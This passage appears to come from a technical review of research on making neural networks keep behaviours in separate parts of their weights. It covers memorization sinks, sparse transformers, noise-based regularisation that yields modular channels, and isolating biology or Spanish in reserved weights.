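Similar methods can concentrate recitation in its own set of neurons, which mostly does not happen in ordinary models. In *Memorization Sinks* (2025), Ghosal and colleagues reserve some neurons for memorisation and activate the same subset of them each time a given passage appears in training. What the model learns from the repetitions can then collect in those neurons, which can be removed. In small models of several sizes, the loss on repeated passages was high with those neurons removed, whereas it was nearly zero after normal training.

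The method requires the developer to recognise each repetition of a passage and switch on the same neurons every time. Isolation was worse when half of these assignments were wrong. The method also failed when each passage switched on too large a share of the neurons. Ghosal and colleagues suspect that training on later passages then overwrites what the neurons have stored.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers in which most weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. The circuits they found for simple tasks were smaller and easier to understand than those in ordinary models. But sparser weights made the models less capable, and the researchers found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to understand. Sparse connections also don't reserve any part of the network for a single behaviour, so two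 circuits could still share neurons.

### Noise that favours separate channels

All these methods need a person to choose the region, the data or the number of connections. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) found that suitable noise can make a network learn the divisions in a task by itself. The network has four inputs and four outputs, and each output depends on just one input. It could keep four separate channels or, equally well, mix the inputs in early layers and unmix them later, which is what it does when trained normally.

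The researchers added random noise to every neuron, with larger noise for more active neurons. Suppose the first output is *f*(*x*₁) + 5*x*₂ − 5*x*₂, with a separate neuron carrying each of the last two terms. Without noise, these terms cancel, so nothing in training discourages them. If each neuron is off by a random 10 per cent, they no longer cancel exactly, and the output contains errors that depend on *x*₂. A network avoids these errors if it keeps *x*₂ out of the neurons that compute the first output.

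For a network with one hidden layer, the expected extra error is

$$\Delta L=\sigma^2\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,|h_j|^{\alpha}$$

where *h*<sub>j</sub> is the activation of hidden neuron *j*, *W*<sub>ij</sub> is its weight to output *i*, σ sets the strength of the noise, and α sets how fast the noise grows with activity. If α is 0, activity drops out and only the familiar penalty on large weights is left. Rotating the hidden neurons does not change that penalty, so it gives the network no reason to separate anything. With α at 1 or 2, four separate channels appeared. Qian and colleagues could also leave out the noise and penalise a quantity like Δ*L* directly, with the same result.

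The penalty worked much less well with tanh neurons than with ReLU-like ones, which matches the contrast in Saha and colleagues' multi-task networks.

Stronger noise produced clearer modules but larger errors on the task. The method also needs a lot of data, because the network has to learn that each output is unaffected by the other inputs. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed grows like *D* × *m*<sup>*D*</sup> for *D* independent inputs. If *m* is 10, two inputs need around 200 examples and four need around 40,000. A language model's tasks don't have a known number of independent inputs, so it is unclear how the result would apply to them.

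### Separation with and without force

A transformer can evidently keep a subject in a separate set of weights, so the architecture cannot be the reason researchers fail to find separate parts in an ordinary model. But ordinary models may still lack such parts. Qian and colleagues' network could have solved its task in a perfectly modular way, but it learned to do so only after they changed the training. Cloud and colleagues noticed something similar in a network that compresses images of handwritten digits. After training on only the digits 0 to 4, it could also reconstruct 5 to 9, presumably because all digits consist of similar strokes. Routing could force the two groups into separate halves of the code, but nothing in ordinary training favoured that separation.

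Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons that strongly preferred biomedical questions in three ordinary models, while Shilov and colleagues forced biology into its own neurons. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ, and Armstrong and colleagues looked only at single neurons. Still, the simplest explanation is that biology shares weights with other topics unless something prevents it. Languages may be easier to separate, since Armstrong and colleagues' models already had separate neurons for them. Shilov and colleagues' first demonstration, which removed Spanish from a bilingual model, was therefore probably an easier case than biology.

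Absorption might be one way that part of a network becomes specialised without anyone intending it. In the bilingual model, unlabelled Spanish stories mostly changed the reserved weights, although training on them could update every weight. In an ordinary network, if a few neurons happened to be useful for a subject early on, later learning about that subject might likewise be concentrated in them. But in the bilingual model, labelled stories kept training the reserved weights throughout, and a chance advantage might be too small to have the same effect.

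The small slowdown from separating biology is also weak evidence that sharing is useless. The 6 per cent measures only how fast the model learned other subjects. It doesn't include how much harder biology was to learn when clearly labelled articles could change only the reserved weights, which would matter to someone who wanted to keep the biology.

Even for a single task, training can determine whether a behaviour sits in a small set of weights or is distributed across the network. A search for a few thousand weights responsible for RoBERTa's ability to classify reviews would succeed in a copy trained with plain gradient descent but fail in one trained with AdamW, even though the two copies have similar accuracy.
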